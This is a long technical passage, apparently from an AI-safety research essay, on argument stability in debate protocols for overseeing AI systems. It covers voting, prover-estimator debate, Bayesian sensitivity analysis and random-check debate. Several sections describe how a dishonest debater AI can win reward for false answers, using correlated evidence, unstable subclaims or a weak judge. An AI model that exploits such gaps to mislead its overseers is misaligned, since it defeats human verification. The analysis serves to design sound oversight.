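Voting can work very well when errors are nearly independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

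They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call received only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the same puzzle and a similar one, calls this set-up atomic decomposition. Because the model isn't given its earlier work, mistakes in that work cannot confuse it.

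For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and has only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

The model was wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, it would have almost no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so tasks with many more steps would need only a few more votes per step.

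Some errors were still correlated. The system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 rounds of voting even with the filter.

The task suited voting because the prompt contained the complete strategy, each position had a single correct move, and the system could immediately check whether two answers matched. The model was also right far more often than wrong on almost every move. If a model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, extra votes make failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a known plan, as in this task, from insight, which is the search for a plan or an idea. They expect insight to be harder to handle by voting because some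 of its uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

The claim that every move was correct has a ρ of at least a million, even for this flawless run. The voting worked because nobody was deliberately arranging the errors.

### Independence as a safety requirement

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice can lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice. Once voting determines which claims count as true, a dishonest Alice can earn a reward for a false answer if independence fails.

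Suppose a function counts as correct if it passes most of eleven tests, all written from the same misread specification. The function is wrong but passes every test. Bob maximizes his reward by predicting the outcome of the vote, so he gives the false claim a high probability. Alice then receives the reward for a correct answer, and the judge, who looks at one of the tests, confirms her answer. Bob has followed the rules of the debate, and the soundness theorem still holds, but it now applies to the question "Does the function pass most of the tests?" instead of "Is the function correct?" Theorem 8.3 relied on independence to ensure that the two questions nearly always have the same answer.

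*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a general danger of letting AI systems supply evidence. People may become overconfident in a claim because an AI system offers many pieces of evidence that look independent but have one source. Adding more human judges may not solve the problem, because human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

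The agenda refers to the 2025 definition of stability. Its questions include how people can tell in practice whether evidence is independent, on which topics s-supportedness holds, and whether a weaker kind of independence would be enough. The agenda also includes finding an equivalent of von Neumann's result for arguments in ordinary language. Under the corrected definition, voting on each part separately cannot be that equivalent, because it leaves ρ at w or more.

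AISI also expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there could invalidate the rest of the argument. Accidental mistakes probably do less damage than deliberate ones. AISI therefore asks for a proof that an argument needs less stability if it only has to be free of deliberate mistakes.

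It also proposes debating whether the evidence is independent. As with the fourteen models that share an assumption, Alice could add a subclaim that her eleven tests have no common source. This would raise ρ by only 1, but her evidence for that subclaim may also have a common source.

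## How can the stability of a probabilistic argument be measured?

The value of ρ describes rules that settle a claim from true-or-false answers. Many real arguments instead combine probabilities and support a decision if the result meets some standard. We can measure the stability of such an argument by treating it as a probabilistic model and finding how far its inputs can change before the decision changes.

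Suppose an auction house thinks an unsigned painting is as likely to be genuine as fake, so the prior odds are even. Three experts examine it independently, and all report that it is genuine. Each expert is right 80% of the time, so each report is four times as likely if the painting is genuine as if it is fake. This factor of four is the report's likelihood ratio. The odds that the painting is genuine are then 1 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

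| Change to the inputs | Odds | Probability that it is genuine | Meets a 95% standard | Meets a 90% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | yes | yes |
| One likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 4 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | yes | yes |
| One report dropped | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | no | yes |
| Two reports dropped | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | no | no |

The stability of the same evidence thus depends on the standard it must meet. A 95% standard requires odds of 19 to 1, so errors in the prior and the reports can together shrink odds of 64 to 1 by a factor of 64/19, or about 3.4, and still meet it. A 90% standard requires odds of only 9 to 1, which allows a factor of about 7.1. Dropping a report resembles testing an empirical finding by dropping data, but with a model one can also weaken a report without removing it.

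Language models usually forecast by listing evidence in prose and then stating a probability, which leaves no explicit inputs to vary. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had models write forecasts in the same form as the painting example. The model first derives a base probability from a quantitative method, then gives each further factor a likelihood ratio and multiplies the base odds by these ratios. It merges factors that share a cause, because multiplying them separately would count the same evidence twice. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this lowered the average squared error of GPT-5.4's forecasts from 0.134 to about 0.12, so making the inputs explicit did not reduce accuracy.

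### Changing one probability at a time

Larger arguments need a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every state of its direct causes. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011, first published in 2002) uses a network about a building. Fire or tampering can set off an alarm, the alarm makes people leave, and someone may report that they are leaving. Fire also causes smoke. If there is a report but no smoke, the probability of tampering is 50%.

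Sensitivity analysis finds the changes that would alter this result. To raise it to 65%, a user could increase the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6%, or cut the chance of a false report from 1% to 0.47%. No change to any one figure in the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would be enough.

When only one parameter x varies, the conclusion always follows a curve of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d). Such a curve can be steep in one place and flat in another. With smoke but no report, for example, the probability of fire is

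0.003165 / (0.9684x + 0.003165),

where x is the chance of smoke without a fire. If x falls from 1% to 0.3%, the probability of fire rises from 25% to 52%. If x falls by the same amount from 50%, the probability of fire changes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Chan and Darwiche also prove bounds that hold in every network. For a parameter x of a two-valued variable and a conclusion with probability y, the slope of the curve is at most

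y(1 − y) / (x(1 − x)).

This implies that, for larger changes, the conclusion's log odds never move further than the parameter's log odds. If one parameter's odds double, the conclusion's odds can at most double or halve.

This guarantee limits how much the odds can change, so it is less useful in a debate, where Alice's reward depends on differences in probability. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a positive test makes it 50% likely. If the disease affected one person in 100, the same test result would make it 91% likely. The prior odds and the odds after the test both grow about tenfold, as the bound allows. But the probability after the test rises by 0.41 when the prior probability rises by only 0.009, which is about 45 times as much.

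### Why imprecise probabilities often do little harm

Experts who build such networks can rarely justify exact probabilities. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) summarises experiments that Pradhan's group published in 1996 on how much this imprecision affects diagnosis. They took three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, the largest with 245 variables, and added random noise to the probabilities. A typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten at the lowest noise level and by a thousand at the highest. The average probability that the networks gave to the true diagnosis still fell only modestly, although it dropped more sharply at the highest noise level.

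Most conclusions were already close to certain, which partly explains the result. With all the medical findings available, the average probability of the true diagnosis was 0.978 before the noise was added. The slope bound contains the factor y(1 − y), which is small when y is near 0 or 1, and Chan and Darwiche offer this as an explanation.

The other part is how the experimenters scored performance. Averaging over many cases lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so average accuracy can stay steady even when decisions change a lot. Henrion and colleagues illustrate this with patients who each have a 70% chance of a disease. One system always assigns 70%, while another assigns 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both get the same average score, 0.56, but a doctor who treats anyone above 60% would treat every patient under the first system and only half of them under the second.

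We should not expect the finding to hold when a conclusion lies near a decision threshold, or when there is too little evidence to push it towards 0 or 1. Parameters near 0 or 1 are also dangerous, because a tiny error in one can change the conclusion a lot. Chan and Darwiche give an example with two independent events, one with a tiny probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε. If we learn that either both happened or neither did, the chance that both happened is 50%. But if the first event's probability is really zero and the second's is still 1 − ε, that chance is zero.

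Henrion and colleagues also note limits to their findings. They expect networks that predict effects from causes to be more sensitive than networks that diagnose causes from effects. In nearly all the links they tested, each disease can produce a symptom by itself, and other kinds of link may behave differently. They used random noise and did not test the systematic biases people show when estimating probabilities. A dishonest estimator's errors are also systematic, so the experiments offer little reassurance about them.

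### Changing several probabilities together

An argument can meet a standard when any one parameter changes but fail it when several change together. In the painting example, halving the prior odds or any one of the three likelihood ratios leaves a probability of 97%, which meets the 95% standard. Halving all four leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which fails even the 90% standard.

Chan and Darwiche found such a case in the building network in their follow-up paper, *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012, first published in 2004). When there is smoke and people are leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. Changing all the figures in the alarm's table together can lower this to 1%, with each figure's odds moving by about a factor of ten. No change to a single figure in the table can do so, so a user who tested the figures one at a time might wrongly conclude that the table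 is irrelevant.

Changing several figures jointly can also achieve the same result with a much smaller change to each. To bring the probability of tampering down to 2.5%, a user can change the odds of one figure in the alarm's table by a factor of 2.7, or the odds of all of them by a factor of about 1.6. Bob uses the same effect when he spreads his doubt over many subclaims. Searching for joint changes within one table takes little more computation than testing single figures, but each additional table multiplies the work by roughly the size of that table.

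Sobol indices measure how much such combinations matter overall. The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's value:

S<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[Y | X<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(Y).

A complete account also needs an index for every combination of inputs, so d inputs require 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 indices. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) explains that Homma and Saltelli therefore introduced a total index, which adds an input's own effect to the effects of all combinations that include it. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), an input's total index equals the index for its own effect only if that effect simply adds to those of the other inputs.

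Suppose each of three expert reports has an independent 10% chance of being worthless, and the decision threshold is 90%. The decision changes if at least two reports are worthless, which happens 2.8% of the time. Each report has a first-order index of 11% but a total index of 60%. The first-order indices add up to only 32%, so about two-thirds of the uncertainty about the decision comes from reports failing together. These combinations matter because of the threshold. On the log-odds scale, the reports' contributions add, so each report's first-order and total indices are equal.

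Sobol indices in this form require the inputs to vary independently. If worthless reports always came in pairs, each would still be worthless 10% of the time, but the decision would change 15% of the time. Fractional block sensitivity, the worst-case measure behind ρ, covers this kind of dependence.

### Would the decision survive if we knew more?

A decision can also change because new facts come to light, even if every probability in the model is correct. Darwiche and Choi introduced the same-decision probability in 2010 to measure this. It is the chance that the decision would stand if someone revealed the facts that are still hidden. For a hypothesis d, evidence e and threshold T, it equals

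Σ P(h | e), summed over every h for which P(d | e, h) ≥ T,

where each h is one possible combination of the hidden facts.

Suppose a fourth expert, as reliable as the others, has not yet examined the painting. An unfavourable report would bring the odds back to 16 to 1, a probability of 94.1%. Under the 90% standard, the decision would stand whatever the fourth expert reports, so the same-decision probability is 100%. Under the 95% standard, it would stand only if the report is favourable, so the same-decision probability is 79%.

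*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) shows that a wide margin does not guarantee a stable decision. In one example, four sensors are used to detect an intruder, two have responded, and the decision threshold is 50%. With one set of sensor reliabilities, the probability of an intruder is 77.5%, but there is a 22% chance that the other two sensors would reverse the decision. With another set, the probability is only 59.9%, but no readings from the other two sensors could reverse the decision. The margin is misleading because it doesn't account for how strong the missing evidence could be.

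The measure can be sensitive to the threshold. In another of their examples, two weak sensors give a 60% probability of an intruder against a threshold of 55%, and the same-decision probability is 53%. One likely combination of the remaining readings would lower the probability of an intruder to 54.7%, just below the threshold. If the threshold were 54%, the same-decision probability would be 76%. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, works out properties of the measure that let users check for this sensitivity.

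Computing the same-decision probability is extremely hard in general. The problem is complete for the complexity class PP<sup>PP</sup>, so it is among the hardest problems in that class. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) explains this class using logical formulas. The typical problem in the familiar class NP is to decide whether any setting of a formula's inputs makes it true, and in PP it is to decide whether most settings do. In PP<sup>PP</sup>, the inputs form two groups, and the problem is to decide whether, for most settings of the first group, most settings of the second make the formula true. The same-decision probability has this double structure because we must go through the combinations of hidden facts and, for each one, compute a probability that itself sums over many cases.

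The problem remains NP-hard even in networks as simple as the painting example, where the pieces of evidence are independent once we know the answer. But many practical cases are manageable. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues reveals hidden facts one at a time and stops once the remaining ones cannot change the decision. On a network with 30 hidden facts and 1.6 billion combinations, it took under 16 seconds, while listing every combination did not finish within 20 minutes.

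The measure's drawback for debate is that it samples the hidden facts from the model's own probabilities. A value of 95% means that surprises are rare if the model is right, but a dishonest estimator can choose the surprise. Only a value of 100% rules out a surprise from any combination of the hidden facts that the model includes, and it doesn't cover facts the model omits. Measuring stability against an adversary requires other methods.

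### How precise are language models' probabilities?

A correct calculation means little if its inputs change each time a model is asked for them. When the wording stays the same, models are fairly consistent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts from a model for each of 6,075 responses to a business survey. About 96% of the variance was between responses and 4% was between repeated forecasts for the same response. The standard deviation between runs was therefore still about a fifth of the overall standard deviation. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that averages all the numbers a model might have given, weighted by how likely each was. With suitable settings, its probabilities differed by no more than 1% between runs.

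Changes in wording have a larger effect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a score for the robustness of stated confidence averaged 0.986 when the experimenters reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence level. Smaller models were less robust. In *I-CALM* (2026), by contrast, four paraphrases barely changed the average squared error of GPT-4o mini, even though it is an older and smaller model. But as with the two diagnostic systems, the average can stay steady while results on individual questions shift a lot.

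Stated probabilities are also coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. A model that answers like this can hardly express the difference between 0.99 and 1, but the probability that a hundred subclaims are all true depends on that difference.

A model's confidence can also depend on whose answer it is rating. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that attributing a chat model's answer to the user lowers the model's confidence in it. Bob rates Alice's claims, so he might underrate true ones without any dishonest intent.

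Probabilities for related claims can also contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. This profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for the open model GPT-OSS-120B on questions about share prices, about 40 times as much as rounding could explain, and reached 1% in 6 of 100 cases. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that extended reasoning does not remove these contradictions, though training on the outcomes of forecasts reduces them.

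Small shifts matter most when they all go in the same direction. If a model estimates the three art experts' reliability at 75% instead of 80%, each likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the painting's probability falls to 96.4%. At 70% reliability, the probability falls to 92.7%, below the 95% standard.

None of these studies measured shifts on the subclaims of a debate, so developers would have to measure them by asking the same questions in several wordings. Repeated sampling averages out random variation but not shifts caused by the wording. If the wording can move every subclaim's probability by s, it can move the conclusion by up to ρs, so a margin smaller than ρs is unreliable. For a shift of three percentage points, the margin must be at least 12 points at ρ = 4. No margin is large enough at ρ = 34 or more, because it would have to exceed 100 points.

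## Can a judge verify that an argument is stable?

A judge can verify that one step of an argument is stable if everyone accepts the rule the step uses and Alice's answers to the subclaims are correct. Verifying a whole argument is much harder because the judge doesn't know the correct answers and a debate reaches only a few of the claims the argument depends on.

### Checking one node

Given the rule and the correct answers, a computer can find ρ by solving a linear programme, without human judgment. The programme has one variable for each set of subclaims that could be wrong together, so its size doubles with every extra subclaim. Ten subclaims give about a thousand sets, and thirty give about a billion. This is rarely the main obstacle in practice, because nodes in prover-estimator debate must have few subclaims anyway to keep Bob small, and for simple votes a formula gives ρ at any size.

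The correct answers are harder to obtain. In their debate protocol, Li and colleagues calculate ρ from the answers Alice claims. She states an answer to every subclaim, Bob solves the programme for those answers, and she loses immediately if ρ is above the agreed limit. This check doesn't disadvantage an honest Alice, because the answers she claims are correct. In prover-estimator debate, Alice never states her answers to the subclaims, so designers would have to require her to do so if they wanted to use this check.

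A dishonest Alice can make an unstable argument pass. Suppose only 46 of 90 papers favour a drug, so ρ is 46. If Alice claims that 60 do, the calculation gives a ρ of 4 instead.

The judge can respond by checking some of the 60 papers at random. If the conclusion were false, the judge would find no mistake in 16 independent draws at most about 1% of the time. But the draws test Alice's conclusion much better than they test ρ. If 55 of the 60 papers are favourable, the true ρ is 5.5 instead of 4, and the judge would find no mistake in 16 draws a quarter of the time.

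### Checking the whole tree

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires stability at every node the debate might reach. A tree with five subclaims per claim and five levels has 781 nodes, and one debate passes through five of them. If each node had an independent 1% chance of being unstable, the tree would contain about eight unstable nodes, but 95% of debates would pass through none of them.

Even one unstable node can do a lot of harm, because Bob can steer the debate towards it. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim where Bob is furthest from the truth, so he can be wrong by one part in a million on the subclaims that lead to the unstable node and tell the truth about all the others.

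Suppose the designers have set the stakes for ρ = 4, but one node just above the judge's claims is an AND of five true subclaims, with ρ = 5. When the debate reaches that node, Bob says that exactly one of the five is false. Alice loses 0.25 in the consistency check and wins back 0.2 from the judge. Her net loss of 0.05 is about 200 times the payoff of 1/4,096 that the theorem guarantees for a fully stable tree.

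Alice can hardly prove in a debate that her tree is stable, because that argument is itself unstable. It depends on all 781 nodes being stable, so it has ρ = 781. Bob's argument that the tree is unstable depends on only one bad node, so it has ρ = 1. So it makes sense to let Bob object, as Li and colleagues do. A calculation settles his objection, so the debaters don't need a second debate about stability, but it covers only the nodes that the debate reaches.

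### Is a check necessary?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can use the protocol without being confident that arguments are stable, because soundness does not depend on stability. They say training should teach Alice to find stable arguments, and if she can't find any, developers will be able to tell from her low average payoff.

Alice's incentive to make stable arguments depends on how Bob behaves. In the example of the program with a hundred functions, an unstable argument earns Alice 0.0625 against an honest Bob, the same as a stable one would. Her payoff drops to −0.1775 only if Bob has learned to exploit the instability. If developers train Bob only to give accurate probabilities, he will not learn to do this, and Alice will have no reason to prefer stable arguments.

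A judge also can't tell from a low payoff whether Alice's answers are wrong or her arguments are unstable. Suppose she averages about 0.03 in that debate, half the guaranteed amount. She may be answering half of the questions wrongly. But she would get the same average if she answered every question correctly but used an argument as unstable as the one about the hundred functions for 13% of them. She may also have good arguments but not yet have learned which of Bob's probabilities to challenge.

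Developers can learn more from the transcripts if Alice records her answers to the subclaims. If those answers are right, ρ is at least Bob's error on the conclusion divided by his largest error on any subclaim. In the example, he is off by 1 on the conclusion and by 0.01 on each function, so ρ is at least 100. Developers can check Alice's answers on practice questions that people have already solved, but those questions may have more stable arguments than the ones developers need debate for.

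The average is even less informative about a single question. As AISI notes, nobody will know in advance whether debate can solve a given problem, and the theorems allow any output on problems it cannot solve. Repeating the debate on one question doesn't help, because the soundness guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose Bob cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one and gives both a probability of 0.5. Alice answers yes to both, then says that both of his probabilities are too high. If the judge settles the claims directly, she loses 0.5 on the true one and gains 0.5 on the false one. The loss and gain cancel on average across the two questions, but if the debate is repeated on the question she answered wrongly, she gets a high payoff every time.

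A high payoff can also come from a weak judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of a set of programming problems and selected the ones a weaker judge model rated highest. As the selection became stricter, the judge accepted more of the selected solutions, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic to the debate counteracted this. The debates did not split claims into subclaims, so they are only indirect evidence about prover-estimator debate, where the judge has an easier task.

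### Estimating sensitivity by trying out the rule

When a rule has too many subclaims for the linear programme, a judge might try to estimate its sensitivity by applying the rule to a limited number of lists of answers. Computer scientists have studied how many lists this takes.

*Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for estimating a rule's total influence, the average number of inputs that are individually decisive when all answers are random. The direct method changes one random input at a time and takes about n/I trials for a rule with n inputs and total influence I. For monotone rules, where making an input false can never make the conclusion true, the paper's algorithm needs only about √n/I.

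The test starts from a random list of answers and changes the true answers to false one at a time. The conclusion can change at most once, so comparing the conclusions at the start and end tests every step in between. With 10,000 inputs, this reduces the work by a factor of about 100, ignoring smaller terms.

*Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2019) uses similar walks to estimate how often random noise changes the conclusion. When the noise flips about one input at a time, this reduces the number of trials by a similar amount. The paper also proves that for rules in general, no method needs substantially fewer trials than plain sampling.

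Both algorithms average over random answers, which is the wrong measure of stability for a debate. They would score a long AND as perfectly stable even when all its subclaims are true and a single error would therefore overturn it.

The walk is more useful if it starts from the answers Alice claims. For a monotone rule and a conclusion she says is true, a judge could switch her answers from true to false one at a time, in random order, until the conclusion fails, and repeat this many times. If no subclaim is reversed in more than a fraction p of the walks, Bob can use the walks as his error distribution, and ρ is at least 1/p.

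With 60 favourable papers out of 90, each walk reverses 15 of the 60, so each favourable paper is reversed in a quarter of the walks and the bound is 4. For the AND of 101 true subclaims, the bound is 101. Both bounds are exact because each rule treats its true subclaims alike. For less regular rules, the walk may miss the most damaging arrangement of errors, so it can prove that an argument is unstable but not that it is stable.

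### Steps the theorems take for granted

AISI's example of an unstable step is spelling out what the question means. A mistake there can undermine even a well-supported conclusion. If someone asks whether a drug is safe, Alice might take "safe" to mean that fewer than 1% of adults have a serious reaction within two years. If the question was about children, 90 papers on adults may be worthless, even if they all agree.

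AISI points out that the theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows such steps, which is unrealistic when people or language models debate in ordinary language. The rule connecting subclaims to a claim is part of the set-up, and the debaters cannot dispute it.

The 2025 definition ruled out arguments with such a step, but under the corrected definition the step is a much smaller problem. Alice can add her interpretation of the question as an extra subclaim, so the conclusion requires both the interpretation and the vote among papers. This raises ρ from 4 to 5. If she has to do this at each of five levels, a useful training signal takes 5<sup>5</sup> debates instead of 4<sup>5</sup>, or about three times as many.

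But someone has to notice that the step exists. If Alice leaves out her interpretation, the linear programme still gives ρ = 4, which is correct for the argument as she wrote it. That argument may not answer the question, though.

Li and colleagues deal with this by requiring a rule that people can easily verify. The rule may reject a decomposition that is correct but hard to verify, and a debater whose decomposition is rejected loses immediately. The judge then has to decide whether the subclaims, if true, would settle the claim. For the claim "the function passes most of these tests", this may be harder than checking any one test.

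Claims of independence raise the same problem. A vote can be stable without independent evidence, but Alice needs such evidence to justify it, as the eleven tests from one misread specification showed.

AISI suggests that debates about independence could use methods that work well only for that question. But the evidence for independence may also have a common source, which raises the same question again. The judge can end this regress by looking up a fact, such as who wrote each test and from which document. That is less helpful if one language model wrote all the tests, since it may have made the same mistake in each, even when working from different documents.

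### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou's experiment illustrates how little one can learn from an average payoff. They trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger language models as judges. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the estimator was right only about 60% of the time. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly improve the reward or the accuracy, although the largest took four days to train.

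The negative reward indicated a problem. In an example transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage. With subclaims like these, no rule connects the answers to the conclusion, so there is no meaningful ρ to calculate.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't match the way language models learn. Their results cannot establish this, because the prover hardly changed from the original model during training. They also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, reasoning that the theory needs a truthful estimator. Such an estimator does not exploit unstable arguments, so the prover had no incentive to find stable ones. They recommend that future experiments first make sure the judge is reliable and the subclaims are relevant,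 then train the estimator separately, and test for obfuscated arguments only once training works.

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau suggested a way to measure how often debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge doesn't, and they argue about whether the proof uses another specific theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which approach is more natural. Pfau intends this as a stand-in for questions about research, such as which experiment to run next.

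The test is easy to score because the experimenters can look up the right answer in the textbook. But Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. If honest debaters often lost, the experimenters would have to find out whether no stable arguments existed or the debaters had failed to find them. They could ask expert mathematicians to look for better arguments and calculate ρ for any they found. A language model acting as judge might have memorized the textbook, so the test would work best with unpublished proofs.

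## Can other debate protocols do without the condition?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate in general needs stability or only their protocol does. Other protocols show that debate can do without it if the debaters can find every error or if they write out the whole argument. If neither holds and the debaters can learn human judgments only by asking for them, a fragile argument takes more work to check under any protocol.

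### A debate with random checks

The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but it has no probabilities to estimate and no growing stakes. It uses the check on ρ and the weighted random draws described earlier:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. She loses if these answers do not imply, through the agreed rule, the answer she has already given.
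3. Bob calculates ρ from her answers. She loses if it is above the agreed limit.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the next round examines Alice's answer to it.
5. After d rounds, the judge settles the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Suppose the question is whether a letter dates from 1640. Under the agreed rule, it does if at least two of three tests (of the paper, the ink and the handwriting) support the date. Three laboratories ran each test, and a test supports the date if at least two of its laboratories say so. The letter fails this standard, but Alice claims that all three tests support the date.

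Overturning her conclusion would take two errors, so ρ = 1.5, and Bob draws each test with probability 1/3. Because the conclusion is false, at least two of her three answers are wrong, and he draws a wrong one at least 2/3 of the time. If the wrong answer he draws is the one about the ink, Alice claims that all three laboratories support it, although at least two do not, so his next draw also finds a wrong answer at least 2/3 of the time. The judge then reads that laboratory's report. Alice loses at least 4/9 of such debates, and her chance of winning eight in a row is below 1%. If the letter dates from 1640 and all nine reports support that date, she can answer truthfully and win every time.

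Alice could also admit that the handwriting counts against her claim and rely on the paper and the ink. A single error would then overturn her conclusion, so ρ = 2, and she loses immediately if the limit on ρ is 1.5. If the designers raise the limit to 2, an honest Alice can defend letters whose results split two to one, but a liar's chance of losing may fall to 1/4.

With only nine reports, the judge might as well read them all. A six-level tree of the same kind has 729 reports, but 51 debates are enough to catch a liar with 99% probability. If every node were an AND of three subclaims, reaching the same probability would take 3,355 debates, over four times the number of reports.

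Bob doesn't need to know anything about old letters. He only solves a linear programme and draws at random, so an ordinary computer program could play his part.

The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has a 40% chance of losing at least one of 51 debates. The developers would then have to compare loss rates, which are about 1% for an honest Alice and at least 9% for a liar.

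The guarantee covers each question separately. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed a guarantee on average across questions was the best possible, but this protocol does better for the same class of arguments. Developers can therefore become more certain of an answer by repeating the debate on that question, which does not work in prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice still needs a stable decomposition and must be able to answer every subclaim in it.

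### The price of an unstable argument

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can check such a tree with far fewer human verdicts. If every node has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup>

verdicts. For ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, that is 1,004. Their own protocol needs 4,714 debates with one verdict each, so it is within a factor of five of the minimum.

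The proof shows that for any plan of asking m questions, some set of errors overturns the conclusion but has at most an m/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of appearing in the answers. The sensitivities multiply because each false subclaim can itself rest on errors spread thinly over the level below.

The protocol is called instance-optimal because this minimum applies to the particular tree under debate. Many lower bounds in computer science only show that some hard case exists. This one depends on several assumptions:

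- Human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn a verdict is to ask for it. The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's.
- All the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If they were all the same, one verdict would settle them.
- The tree is fixed. A different argument for the same conclusion may be cheaper to check.

Unstable arguments can therefore be debated if the designers raise the limit on ρ and run more debates. For a tree of ANDs whose subclaims are all true, this takes about one verdict for each claim at the bottom, so recursion saves no work over judging those claims directly.

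A single fragile step is much easier to accommodate. Li and colleagues limit ρ at each node separately, but their proof also works with a limit on the product of the sensitivities along a branch. For four levels with ρ = 4 and one AND of twenty, that product is 5,120. With a limit of 20 at every node, it could reach 3.2 million.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need stability as long as human verdicts are clear-cut. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step, reading only the earlier steps it depends on. An honest Bob can find any false step because he can carry out the whole argument himself and compare. The number of steps doesn't matter, since the judge checks only one.

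The factoring trick fails here because Alice would have to write a line for every possible factor, far more than she can produce.

The drawback is that each honest debater's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps T, which is about q<sup>d</sup> for a full tree. The debaters must also predict human verdicts accurately, since they cannot ask a person about every step. The lower bound counts the verdicts Bob has to know as well as the judge's, so needing only one verdict from the judge does not contradict it.

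The paper also considers verdicts that vary from person to person. For example, Alice might exclude a study of caffeine and learning as flawed and say that three-quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people about that one study.

When verdicts vary, the protocol again needs a condition much like stability. The argument must be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each verdict shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than Kδ. Averaging many people's yes-or-no answers easily meets this condition, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because tiny errors about each person can make the result unpredictable.

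K resembles ρ but covers only independent errors. If the verdicts are clear-cut, K is about 100 for an AND of 100 true subclaims and below 2 for a large unanimous vote.

The number of verdicts on the disputed step grows with K², because detecting an error of size 1/K takes a sample of about K² people. With the constants in the printed proof, even K = 1 takes about 20 million verdicts, so the theorem shows how the number grows but gives no realistic estimate of it.

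### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define and study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly.

Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and Alice's values for the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits.

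This works for the most fragile questions. The question of whether a million inputs contain an odd number of 1s has ρ = 1,000,000, because any single error changes the answer. A circuit of about three million gates can compute the answer, so the judge reads about 25 bits. For every problem that a debate of manageable length can decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

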